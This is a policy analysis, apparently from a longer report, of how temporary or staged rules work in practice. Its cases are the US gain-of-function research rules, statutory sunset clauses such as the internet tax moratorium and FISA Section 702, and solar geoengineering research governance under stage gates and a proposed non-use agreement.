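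The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that NIH and other agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, thinks the new policy's wording is so uncertain that it could prove either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall considers the policy an attempt to discourage infectious disease research altogether. Experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that its limits could leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks.

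The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson disagrees. In *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, he praises the policy and asks for one example of dangerous gain-of-function work that has helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. The MERS experiments may be an example, since testing treatments required mice that could fall ill with the virus. But those experiments adapted the virus to mice, not to people, so they do not justify work that makes a virus spread better among humans.

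### Can the same machinery tighten?

The government can stop funded research quickly by announcing a pause, as it did in 2014 and 2025, but it has found writing precise restrictions much harder. Both gain-of-function pauses stopped a broad range of work first, and officials then spent more than a year deciding what to allow. When NIH relaxed its rules, by contrast, it could consider one class of experiment at a time and cite tests on that class.

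Evidence of safety is also easier to collect than evidence of danger. If each experiment had a 0.3% chance of causing an accident, the chance of 1,000 experiments without one would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A thousand clean experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that the risk is below 0.3% each. It would take about 30,000 clean experiments to show that the risk is below 0.01%. Laboratories working with K-12 could build such a record safely, but nobody should test the risk of a pandemic virus this way. Officials who want tighter rules usually have to argue from rare accidents and estimates that other experts dispute.

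A visible failure can overcome this difficulty. In 1996 NIH proposed ending its advisory committee's power to approve experiments that put new genes into people, according to the Federal Register (1996). Approval would pass to the Food and Drug Administration, which already had legal authority over such experiments. NIH tightened its guidelines in 2000, but only after a death that everyone could connect to the research, that of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial, in 1999. Under the new guidelines, researchers could not enrol patients until the committee had finished reviewing the trial.

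Tightening the rules also depends on cooperation from people who expect to lose by it. Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher first judges whether a project is dangerous. Each year, the review body may randomly audit no more than 25% of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. To deter false declarations, the government can bar offenders from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

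Funding conditions are less effective at enforcing a ban than at maintaining rules that are being loosened. Private companies had little reason to avoid a system that was giving them more freedom, but a researcher who loses a federal grant may look for private or foreign money. According to the policy, only new legislation can stop all such work by American organisations. A funding rule also cannot withdraw knowledge that is already public. Scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and a ban on recreating extinct pathogens does not remove the published genetic sequence.

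NIH may find it easier to tighten its rules if it offers researchers something in return. In August 2026 it proposed replacing its fifty-year-old recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy on all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) combines this wider scope with less paperwork for low-risk research. For example, institutions would give NIH a written assurance every four years instead of annual updates on their biosafety committees, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). NIH was still considering the draft in mid-November.

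### Did Asilomar set the terms?

Scholars including Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut argue that Asilomar narrowed the debate for decades. The organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of genetically altering people. All five organisers held posts in the life sciences, according to a list of the *Organizing Committee for the International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. On this view, scientists defined the problem as one that scientists could solve, and the public could comment only afterwards.

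Berg replied that the meeting had little time and an urgent safety question to settle, and that uses such as gene therapy were still too speculative. A wider agenda might well have prevented agreement in four days. These are good reasons for the meeting's narrow agenda, but they do not explain why the same people should have had so much influence over what followed.

In December 1978 the government added 14 people to the NIH advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. Earlier, in July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, had halted the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The council allowed the experiments to go ahead in February 1977 with extra safeguards. The panel showed that people without training in the field could reach a workable decision in a few months.

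Oversight has changed more in who takes part than in how it works. The review body planned in 2026 is to include experts in law enforcement, national security and ethics, who were absent from the group that organised Asilomar. But the government still relies on grant conditions and committees within each institution, and researchers still make the first assessment of their own work. Some of this may be path dependence, since universities have built offices and careers around the system. The people planning an experiment also usually know most about what it might produce, which would be a reason for any replacement system to start with their assessment too.

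## Temporary statutes in the United States: renewed, made permanent or lapsed

Congress has often written an expiry date into a statute, so that the law ends unless both chambers and the president act again. NIH's 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering, by contrast, stayed in force unless officials changed them. Congress repeatedly renewed a 1998 ban on taxing internet access and then made it permanent. It has kept extending a 2004 ban on most safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft. It made most of the temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 permanent, but let one of the most disputed lapse in 2020.

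### The internet tax moratorium

In October 1998, when about a quarter of American homes were online, Congress barred states and cities from taxing internet access for three years. Supporters feared that thousands of local tax authorities would otherwise burden a young industry. States that already taxed access could continue, and the others would be free to start if the moratorium expired.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
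|---|---|
| 21 October 2001 | Let the moratorium lapse for five weeks, then on 28 November extended it to 1 November 2003 |
| 1 November 2003 | Let it lapse for 13 months, then in December 2004 extended it retroactively to 1 November 2007 |
| 1 November 2007 | Extended it the day before to 1 November 2014 |
| 1 November 2014 | Extended it through stopgap budget laws into December, then to 1 October 2015 |
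| 1 October 2015 | Extended it through stopgap budget laws into December, then to 1 October 2016 |
| 1 October 2016 | Made it permanent on 24 February 2016 |

The 13-month lapse did not lead to many new taxes, probably because states expected Congress to renew the moratorium. Arthur called this effect adaptive expectations. Internet providers had organised to defend the moratorium, and by 2016 most households had an untaxed internet bill, so any politician who let the moratorium end risked blame for a new charge.

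States and cities wanted the revenue, and some senators used the renewal date as leverage, hoping to pair an extension with a law letting states collect sales tax from online retailers based elsewhere. In 2016 they gave up the recurring deadline in exchange for a political promise, as the non-nuclear countries had in 1995. Senate leaders promised to take up the sales tax separately, but it was the Supreme Court, not Congress, that gave states the power to collect it, in 2018.

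Congress did arrange some evaluation. The 1998 law created a 19-member commission, which needed a two-thirds majority to make formal recommendations. It reported in 2000 without reaching that majority on its main proposals. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined which services the moratorium covered and how much revenue states might lose. Neither body established whether the ban had led more people to go online. States that still taxed access could have been compared with those that did not, but Congress did not make renewal depend on such a comparison, and the permanent law ended the taxing states' exemption in 2020.

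The moratorium on taxing internet access is weak evidence of technological lock-in. The obstacle is political, since states already tax telephone bills and could add internet access fairly easily if Congress let them. Liebowitz and Margolis would also ask whether making the moratorium permanent was a mistake. Supporters of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws have nevertheless cited the internet tax moratorium as a model.

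### The spaceflight learning period

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private space launches and protects people on the ground. A law of 23 December 2004 barred it for eight years from regulating the safety of people on board, except to restrict designs or practices that had caused serious injury, death or a dangerous near miss. Companies had to warn passengers in writing that the government had not certified the vehicle as safe. The moratorium, known as a "learning period", was meant to let companies gain experience before the FAA wrote rules.

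Experience with passenger flights built up slowly. When the learning period's ban was first due to expire, on 23 December 2012, no company had carried a paying passenger under an FAA licence, and regular passenger flights began only in 2021. In February 2012 Congress extended the ban to 1 October 2015, and in September 2015 it added six months. In November 2015, a year after a crash killed a test pilot of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, Congress extended the ban to 1 October 2023. Short extensions then moved the date to January, March and May 2024, and a law of May 2024 moved it to 1 January 2028.

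A time limit suits a trial only if evidence arrives at a predictable rate. Congress could instead have set the ban on regulation to expire after, say, 200 passenger flights, much as MacAskill suggests having some laws expire after a certain amount of computation. But a company that opposed regulation could then have delayed it by flying less, and the passengers on those 200 flights would have had no more protection than passengers have now.

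In the spaceflight case, Congress went against the independent review that the 2015 law had required. The research organisation RAND delivered the review in 2023 and recommended letting the learning period end as planned, with the FAA and industry preparing for regulation. Companies replied that they had flown too little, in vehicles too different from one another, to justify common rules. This argument is reasonable, but it becomes harder to accept with each extension, because companies have meanwhile built vehicles that later rules might force them to change.

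Expiry would have restored the FAA's power to write safety rules, but the agency would then have needed years to propose and adopt them. Even after a lapse in 2028, passengers would therefore rely mainly on written warnings for some time.

### The Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were set to expire at the end of 2005, which helped win over members who were uneasy about them. One of these provisions, Section 215, let the FBI obtain a secret court order for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation.

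| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended all sixteen provisions to 3 February and then 10 March 2006; on 9 March made fourteen permanent and extended Section 215 and one on roving wiretaps to 31 December 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended both to 28 February 2010 |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended both to 28 February 2011 |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended both to 27 May 2011 |
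| 27 May 2011 | Extended both to 1 June 2015 |
| 1 June 2015 | Let both lapse for a day, then extended them to 15 December 2019 with new limits |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended both to 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | Did not renew either |

When Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, most of the public and many members of Congress did not know how the government used it. In May 2006, two months after the first long renewal, a secret court had approved its use to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The government offered members classified briefings, but not all of them learned of the programme. The programme became public only when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents in June 2013.

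The government later argued in court that Congress had endorsed this reading of the law by renewing it. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in May 2015, because members could hardly have approved an interpretation they did not know about. If the court had accepted it, uninformed renewals would have strengthened the programme's legal basis.

Once the facts were public, the expiry date strengthened the critics' position. In 2014 a federal privacy oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Supporters of an unchanged extension did not have enough votes in 2015, and Congress banned the bulk collection as part of the renewal. Jefferson's argument for expiry fits this case well, since the critics would otherwise have needed to pass a repeal. But the public learned the facts from a leak, after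 earlier deadlines had passed without revealing them.

In March 2020 the House passed another extension. The Senate amended it in May, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House abandoned the bill. An older, narrower law on business records came back into force. But a transition clause let the FBI keep using Section 215 in investigations that had begun before the deadline, and investigations into terrorist groups or foreign spy services can stay open for years. If legislators want a power to end promptly when it expires, they also need to set a deadline for work already under way.

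### Section 702: a law that expired while its programme continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also pick up messages between Americans and those targets, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant.

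Congress passed a temporary surveillance law in August 2007, which expired in February 2008, and replaced it with Section 702 that July. Section 702 was first due to expire on 31 December 2012. Congress renewed it until 31 December 2017, then until 31 December 2023, and then until 20 April 2026, with short extensions into January 2018 and April 2024 before the last two renewals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress has amended the law mainly when renewing it.

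The 2024 renewal both restricted and expanded the government's power. It barred the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target, and it required FBI staff to get approval before most searches for Americans. But it also added drug trafficking to the subjects of surveillance and widened the range of companies the government can compel to help. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, called that range "dizzying". A renewal date can therefore help those who want to expand a power as well as those who want to limit it.

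The 2026 deadline produced a series of votes but no lasting renewal:

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five years with changes, or 18 months without | The House blocked both |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Three years with limited changes | The House approved it, 235 to 191 |
| 30 April | Extension to 12 June | Passed, with a House vote of 261 to 111 |
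| 5 June | The House's three-year bill | The Senate refused to take it up, 47 to 52 |
| 11 June | Another short extension | The House rejected it, 198 to 218 |

Part of the dispute was over whether the FBI should need a warrant, but several obstacles had little to do with surveillance. House leaders had added a ban on a government digital currency to the three-year bill to win over Republican critics, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Democrats opposed the June extension because Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing official, acting intelligence director. Trump later demanded that Congress pass his elections bill together with any renewal, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. These examples show how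 a renewal date gives bargaining power to anyone who can block the renewal.

Section 702 expired on 12 June, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force run until their own expiry dates. A special intelligence court approves the programme for up to a year at a time. It issued its latest order on 17 March, about a month before the April deadline. The agencies could therefore keep collecting for nine months after the law expired.

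This default protected the country from a sudden loss of intelligence but made the deadline much less urgent. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the intelligence director since July, told Congress the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies stopped cooperating.

The firmer deadline is 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target and would need to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. It has about 350,000 targets, so it could not simply move the whole programme to that procedure. The agencies have organised much of their work around Section 702, and the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

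A lapse can also remove safeguards. The expiry repealed neighbouring sections of the law that govern surveillance of Americans abroad. In June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap in intelligence. If a president claims the power to continue surveillance without Congress, expiry may end the statutory limits but not all of the surveillance.

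Congress had more evidence about Section 702 than about the other measures. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though part of the fall came before the 2024 renewal. That renewal required a report from the Justice Department's inspector general, which arrived six months before the April 2026 deadline. He found that 98.6% of searches in the year to April 2025 had followed the rules. At the 2025 volume, the remaining 1.4% would be about 100 improper searches a year. But he found the FBI's auditing office understaffed, and he could not conclude that its problems were "entirely in the past".

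The intelligence court's March ruling gives a reason to doubt these figures. The court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. Searches not recorded as searches would be missing from both the total and the compliance rate. The government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September 2026 but had released neither by late October, so most people following the debate could not read the most recent judicial assessment of the programme.

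The timing of the vote was itself disputed. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a renewal before the Congress elected in November took office. One, Jim Himes, had warned officials that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Critics wanted to wait for the same reason. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) records the opposition of that campaign group and 26 others to adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, where members could not easily vote separately on a warrant requirement. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November.

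### What research finds about sunset clauses

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen gives the most developed case for temporary laws in "Temporary Legislation" (2007). He argues that they suit new and poorly understood risks, because legislators can act quickly, watch the results and decide again with better information. They also shift power from the executive towards Congress, because a president can veto the repeal of a permanent law but cannot extend a temporary one without Congress's consent. Gersen does not consider temporary laws better in general, since each renewal takes legislative time and gives interest groups another chance to lobby.

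Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). An experimental law applies a new rule for a limited time, usually to a limited group or area, so that officials can compare the results with what happens elsewhere. It needs a stated aim and an evaluation plan from the start. The internet tax moratorium, the spaceflight learning period, the Patriot Act powers and Section 702 were all temporary, but none was really an experiment by this standard. The tax moratorium came closest because some states kept their taxes, but Congress had exempted those states to protect their revenue, not to create a comparison.

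Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recommends sunset clauses partly because an end date makes legislators more willing to support bold measures. He acknowledges that sponsors can also use the promise of a later review to win opponents' votes for a law that then becomes permanent. Suppose a legislator thinks an emergency power will do 30 units of good in its first four years and then 10 units of harm a year for twenty years. If it is certain to expire after four years, she should vote for it. If it might be renewed for another twenty years, she should vote for it only if she thinks the chance of renewal is below 15% (30/200). Fourteen of the sixteen Patriot Act provisions became permanent at their first review, so a legislator who reasoned this way in 2001 would have needed to be much more cautious.

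Systematic counts are scarce, and their results are mixed. Starting in 1976, thirty-six American states passed sunset laws, which put government agencies on a schedule of review and expiry. The campaign group Common Cause reported in 1982 that states had abolished nearly one in five of the roughly 1,500 agencies they had reviewed, and had kept fewer than half with little or no change. The reviews clearly had some effect, but many of the agencies were small, and about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990.

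Many federal programmes have authorisations that expire, but the expiry dates put little pressure on legislators because Congress can keep funding the programmes through its annual spending laws. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that Congress had provided about $516 billion for 2024 for activities whose authorisations had expired.

Mandatory reviews without an expiry date also vary greatly in effect. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 but changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases. The difference may reflect which rules the agencies chose to review and how seriously they took the work.

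There seems to be no complete count of how many federal laws with sunset clauses have been renewed, made permanent or allowed to lapse, and the well-known examples may be misleading. Suppose that 60 of every 100 temporary laws lapse and Congress renews the other 40. If researchers hear about one in twenty of the lapses but half of the renewals, they will know of 3 lapses and 20 renewals. From these 23 cases, they would conclude that Congress renews 87% of temporary laws rather than 40%.

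The bias could also run the other way. Surveillance powers attract organised opponents and close votes, while Congress can extend a minor tax rule inside a long budget bill with almost no debate. Famous laws do not always survive, either. Congress let its ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in September 2004, after ten years. Gun owners and manufacturers had organised against that ban, whereas internet providers and space companies had organised to keep theirs.

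## Solar geoengineering: stage gates against a non-use agreement

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a small share of sunlight back into space. It might be much harder to stop once countries used it on a large scale. Nobody does so today, so the dispute is mostly about research. Some funders let experiments go ahead in steps, and a project has to pass a review, called a stage gate, before it gets money for the riskier ones. Opponents want governments to agree not to use the technology and to stop funding its development.

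The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in a similar way. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the average global temperature fell by about 0.5°C for more than a year, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026). Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, estimates that a million tonnes of its particles a year would produce about the same cooling for some $10 billion. The particles would fall out after about a year, so somebody would have to keep replacing them.

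### Termination shock

Reflecting sunlight does not remove carbon dioxide, which keeps accumulating. If large-scale spraying suddenly stopped, the particles would soon be gone and the warming they had masked would return quickly, an effect called termination shock. The Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert warns in La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global* that catastrophic warming could follow within a few years.

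An example with invented numbers shows why the speed of stopping matters. Suppose spraying hides 1°C of warming, and the world would warm by 0.2°C a decade without it. If spraying stops overnight and 0.7°C of the hidden warming returns within ten years, the world warms by 0.9°C in that decade, four and a half times the usual rate. If governments instead phase out spraying evenly over fifty years, the returning warming adds only about 0.2°C a decade to the usual 0.2°C.

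Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people had overstated the danger of termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if spraying stopped suddenly, because governments would have strong reasons to restart quickly and could keep spare equipment in several countries. That makes an accidental shock less likely, but somebody would still have to be able and willing to spray for decades.

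A sunset clause would therefore be dangerous in a treaty that authorised spraying. If the treaty expired after twenty years without being renewed, the default would be termination shock, and any member with a veto could threaten the others with it. Drafters could make a gradual phase-out the default instead, but would then need to ensure that somebody paid for it.

### The SPICE balloon

Britain's research councils tried a stage gate on the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project, which had a grant of £1.6 million. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also wanted to test a way of delivering particles through a pipe held up by a balloon. A working system would need a pipe 20 kilometres long. Parkhill and Pidgeon describe the planned test as a one-kilometre version that would probably pump only fresh water. It would have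 shown how the pipe and balloon moved and whether computer models predicted this correctly, but it could not have provided any evidence about cooling.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held back the money for the test until an independent panel had reviewed it. The panel met in June 2011 and applied five criteria:

| Criterion | The panel's view in 2011 |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks and can keep them acceptable | Met |
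| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team explains the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| The team has described possible uses and effects, and has a way to keep them under review | More work needed |
| The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think | More work needed |

An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two criteria and let the test go ahead. The other three concerned what the test might lead to. In September 2011 the research councils postponed the test so that the team could do more work on those three criteria, while environmental groups campaigned against the test.

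In a study by Pidgeon (2013), almost all the members of the public who took part were willing to let the trial proceed, but very few were comfortable with using stratospheric aerosols.

The panel never had to give a final answer, because the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called off the test in May 2012. According to Scientific American's *Canceled*, he thought it "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment" but considered a field trial premature while there were no rules for such experiments. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, the engineer Hugh Hunt said the team was tired of waiting.

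A patent application describing the apparatus SPICE would use also contributed to the decision. Hunt and two others had filed it before anyone proposed the project. The funders knew about it before they awarded the grant, but some members of the team learned of it only much later, according to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*. Nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing, but none of the five criteria covered who might profit from the technology, an odd omission from a review meant to consider its wider effects.

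SPICE is therefore weaker evidence for stage gates than it first appears. The gate delayed the test, but the researchers cancelled it, partly over an issue the gate review had not covered. Much of the early commentary on the case also came from scholars who had taken part in it.

### From SCoPEx to ARIA

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have gone further. The scientists planned to release up to about two kilograms of particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved. It would have been the first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection, according to Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*

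SCoPEx relied mainly on Harvard research money and private gifts, so it did not face a public funder's stage gate. Shaw and Stock record in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the university set up an external advisory committee in 2019. Two years later the team planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without any field test.

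Jinnah and Talati, who had served on Harvard's advisory committee, concluded with their co-authors that common rules written in advance could reduce the tension around small experiments. SPICE and SCoPEx each had to work out their own procedures while opponents were already organising.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has since written more detailed rules. In 2025 it announced 22 projects under a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate, five of them with outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* requires the effects of any outdoor experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and bans the release of toxic materials. Teams have to commission an independent environmental and legal assessment and consult local people, who can help redesign the experiment. A committee of outside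 experts then examines the plan.

The committee can reject a plan once and demand changes. If it objects to the revised plan, it can only advise against funding, and ARIA's chief executive decides. ARIA has promised to publish the advice before an approved experiment begins and to explain any decision not to follow it. ARIA chose the committee's first members and pays them, which limits their independence, but they may criticise ARIA's decisions publicly.

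The funded teams have also signed a pledge to publish their experimental data and license their patents free of charge for research. This deals with part of the problem that SPICE ran into, but a patent holder might still be able to charge a government that wanted to use the technology.

In December 2025 the committee made its first known recommendation on an outdoor experiment. It supported pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it, subject to conditions, and ARIA (2025) released the money. Symes (2026) reports in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that by April 2026 that team was working in northern Canada and another was continuing tests of cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef. Cloud brightening means spraying droplets of seawater upwards so that clouds reflect more sunlight. The other three experiments were still at the first planning stage, and none had a confirmed site in Britain.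 Exame's *Cientistas estudam usar sal para 'clarear' nuvens e reduzir calor na Terra* (2026) reports that one of the teams does not expect field tests before 2028. ARIA's procedure has therefore not yet been tested on the hardest case, an outdoor experiment on stratospheric aerosols.

### Can research itself cause lock-in?

The 24-hour rule covers an experiment's effects on the environment, but critics of staged research worry more about how the research affects people and institutions. In a 2014 article on path dependence in geoengineering, Rose Cairns described how feedbacks, from ways of talking about a technology to its physical infrastructure, can make the technology hard to abandon even after evidence of harm appears. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon asked in 2019 whether societies might be "sleepwalking into lock-in", and thought research governance should guard against this for the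 sake of future people.

Research could create lock-in through each of the increasing returns Arthur identified. Researchers build careers and skills around a method and apply for grants to continue. Laboratories and monitoring systems are expensive to set up and cheap to keep using. Patent holders gain if somebody uses their invention. Politicians who expect a cooling technology to be ready by 2050 may cut emissions more slowly, which would make them more likely to need it. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, from Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, lists lock-in through research among the ethical concerns.

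Defenders of research reply that if small tests led inevitably to large ones, fewer projects would have failed at the first step. SPICE never flew its balloon, and SCoPEx never released its particles. The Arctic Ice Project, which explored spreading reflective glass beads over sea ice, also ended its research amid environmental concerns.

These cancellations are good evidence that opponents can stop a particular project. They are weaker evidence about the whole field, which has grown. ARIA's programme has about 35 times the budget of SPICE, though it covers many more projects. It now funds Watson to fly drones through volcanic plumes, and Talati sits on its oversight committee, so expertise from the cancelled projects has carried over to new experiments and their oversight. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik (Heatmap, *Geoengineering’s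 Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much of this growth comes from earlier research. The world had warmed by 1.4°C by 2025, and interest in cooling it would probably have grown even without SPICE. To show lock-in, critics would need to find decisions that funders made only because of past investment.

Defenders also argue that a lack of knowledge closes options. Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, warns that without objective evidence, governments might deploy these technologies with little public scrutiny. In *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024), the economist Gernot Wagner argues that when responsible researchers withdraw, they leave room for irresponsible ones.

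Critics of research fear that it will make use of the technology much more likely, while defenders expect it to make use much less harmful. Suppose that without research there is a 10% chance that some government will use the technology in an emergency, causing a net harm of 100. The expected harm is 10. If research would reduce the harm from use to 40, it would lower the expected harm as long as the chance of use stayed below 25%, since 0.25 × 40 is also 10. How much research would actually change the chance of use or the harm is unknown. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that research weakens efforts to cut emissions, which would count against it even if the technology were never used.

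Better evidence helps only if governments use it. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies of how deployment decisions might be made. Politics and strategic competition tended to drive the negotiations, and participants often overlooked scientific experts.

### What a small trial can show

Stage gates work best when people learn enough from each step to judge the next one. Tests of pipes, sprays and particles can settle engineering questions in this way. They reveal much less about the effects on monsoons or harvests, which depend on how the whole climate responds. Pierrehumbert argues in Último Segundo that small tests cannot answer questions at the scale of the planet.

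Natural variation makes even a real cooling trial hard to read. Suppose researchers compare n years of spraying with n years without it. If chance moves the annual figure by a typical amount σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). For an effect of size d to be at least twice that error, they need

n ≥ 8 × (σ/d)².

If spraying cools the world by 0.1°C and the yearly variation is also 0.1°C, detecting the cooling takes eight years with spraying and eight without. If a region's yearly rainfall varies by five times the effect of spraying, detecting that effect takes 8 × 25 = 200 years with spraying and 200 without. Climate models and satellite measurements could shorten these times, but the regional effects would remain much harder to detect than the global cooling.

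Spraying five times as much would cut the rainfall figure to eight years if the effect grew in proportion. By then the particles would be masking about 0.5°C of warming, and a sudden stop would start to become dangerous. Collingridge's dilemma applies to the atmosphere itself, because a trial small enough to stop safely may be too small to reveal regional harm. Stage gates cannot remove this difficulty, but increasing the spraying slowly and planning its phase-out would reduce the danger.

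### A non-use agreement

In 2022, Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed a definitive settlement, the International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. Governments would stop funding the development of the technology, ban outdoor experiments on their territory, refuse patents, decline to deploy technology that others had developed, and oppose its adoption as a policy option in international institutions. The agreement would not prohibit climate research in general. Hundreds of researchers have signed a letter supporting the proposal, and African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in 2023.

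The case for a non-use agreement rests only partly on scientific uncertainty. Its supporters also argue that today's international institutions could not control the global temperature fairly, and that hopes of an easy fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. If they are right about fairness, more data on particles would not change the decision, so further experiments would have little option value. Someone who thinks institutions could improve, or that severe warming might be worse than unfair control, has more reason to keep the option open.

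Governments could repeal a non-use agreement more easily than they could end large-scale spraying, which is an important advantage. But repeal would not immediately give them a tested technology. If research takes twenty years, a government that wants the option by 2050 has to start by 2030. A government that left the agreement in 2045 would be free to spray but would know little about how to do it safely.

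In a 2010 decision, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty whose members include nearly every country but not the United States, invited governments to prevent geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until it had an "adequate scientific basis" and its risks had been properly considered. The invitation was to apply in the absence of effective global controls. The decision exempts small-scale studies in a controlled setting if researchers need specific data and assess the effects beforehand.

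| Arrangement | Whom it restrains | Default if nobody agrees on anything more |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's stage gate | Teams that want ARIA's money for an outdoor experiment | The experiment gets no money |
| The 2010 decision | Governments, which it asks to act but does not legally bind | The request stands |
| The proposed non-use agreement | Governments that join, and people and companies under their laws | The restrictions continue |

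The 2010 wording works as a moratorium that can end once the scientific basis is adequate, and it comes closest to allowing research while holding back use. But it appoints nobody to decide when the basis is adequate, and it leaves unclear whether an outdoor test can count as a controlled setting. A strict non-use agreement would make the scientific condition harder to meet, because it would stop many of the experiments that might supply the evidence. The moratorium could then become permanent in practice without anyone deciding that it should.

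### Companies outside the gate

ARIA can refuse to fund an experiment, but that does not stop a company with its own investors from running it. POST estimates that solar geoengineering research received about $340 million worldwide from 2007 to 2025, roughly half from public sources. Commercial and philanthropic funders provided more than $60 million in 2025, over a third of their total for the whole period.

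Most of that probably came from one investment round at Stardust. Young's (2026) *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* reports that the company has now raised $75 million and wants governments as customers. It has also hired a lobbying firm in Washington. Latitude Media's *Inside the most sophisticated plan for solar geoengineering* reports that Stardust aims to be ready for deployment this decade but says it will not deploy without authorisation from several governments. As of September 2026, it had carried out only laboratory tests, according to La Capital.

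A much smaller American company, Make Sunsets, is already releasing sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and selling "Cooling Credits" to pay for it. The amounts are far too small to affect the global climate. Harvard's scientists, by contrast, spent years failing to get approval for an outdoor test with about two kilograms of material.

Both sides of the research debate regard these companies as evidence for their view. ARIA cites venture-backed firms as a reason to fund independent research, while opponents see them as the commercial interest they had warned about. *Solar geoengineering for profit*, a post from the non-use campaign by Bruggink, Low and colleagues, asks why advocates are surprised by Stardust's fundraising. David Keith, a co-founder of SCoPEx, told CNN that proprietary technology and the pursuit of profit conflict with the transparency this research needs.

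The companies strengthen the lock-in argument. A university team that loses its grant can move to another subject, but a company whose only product is a cooling system needs a buyer. Its investors have a reason to press for use even if the evidence is unfavourable. Stardust's dependence on government customers gives governments leverage over it, but they would be using that leverage only after the company had developed the technology, and probably during a climate emergency.

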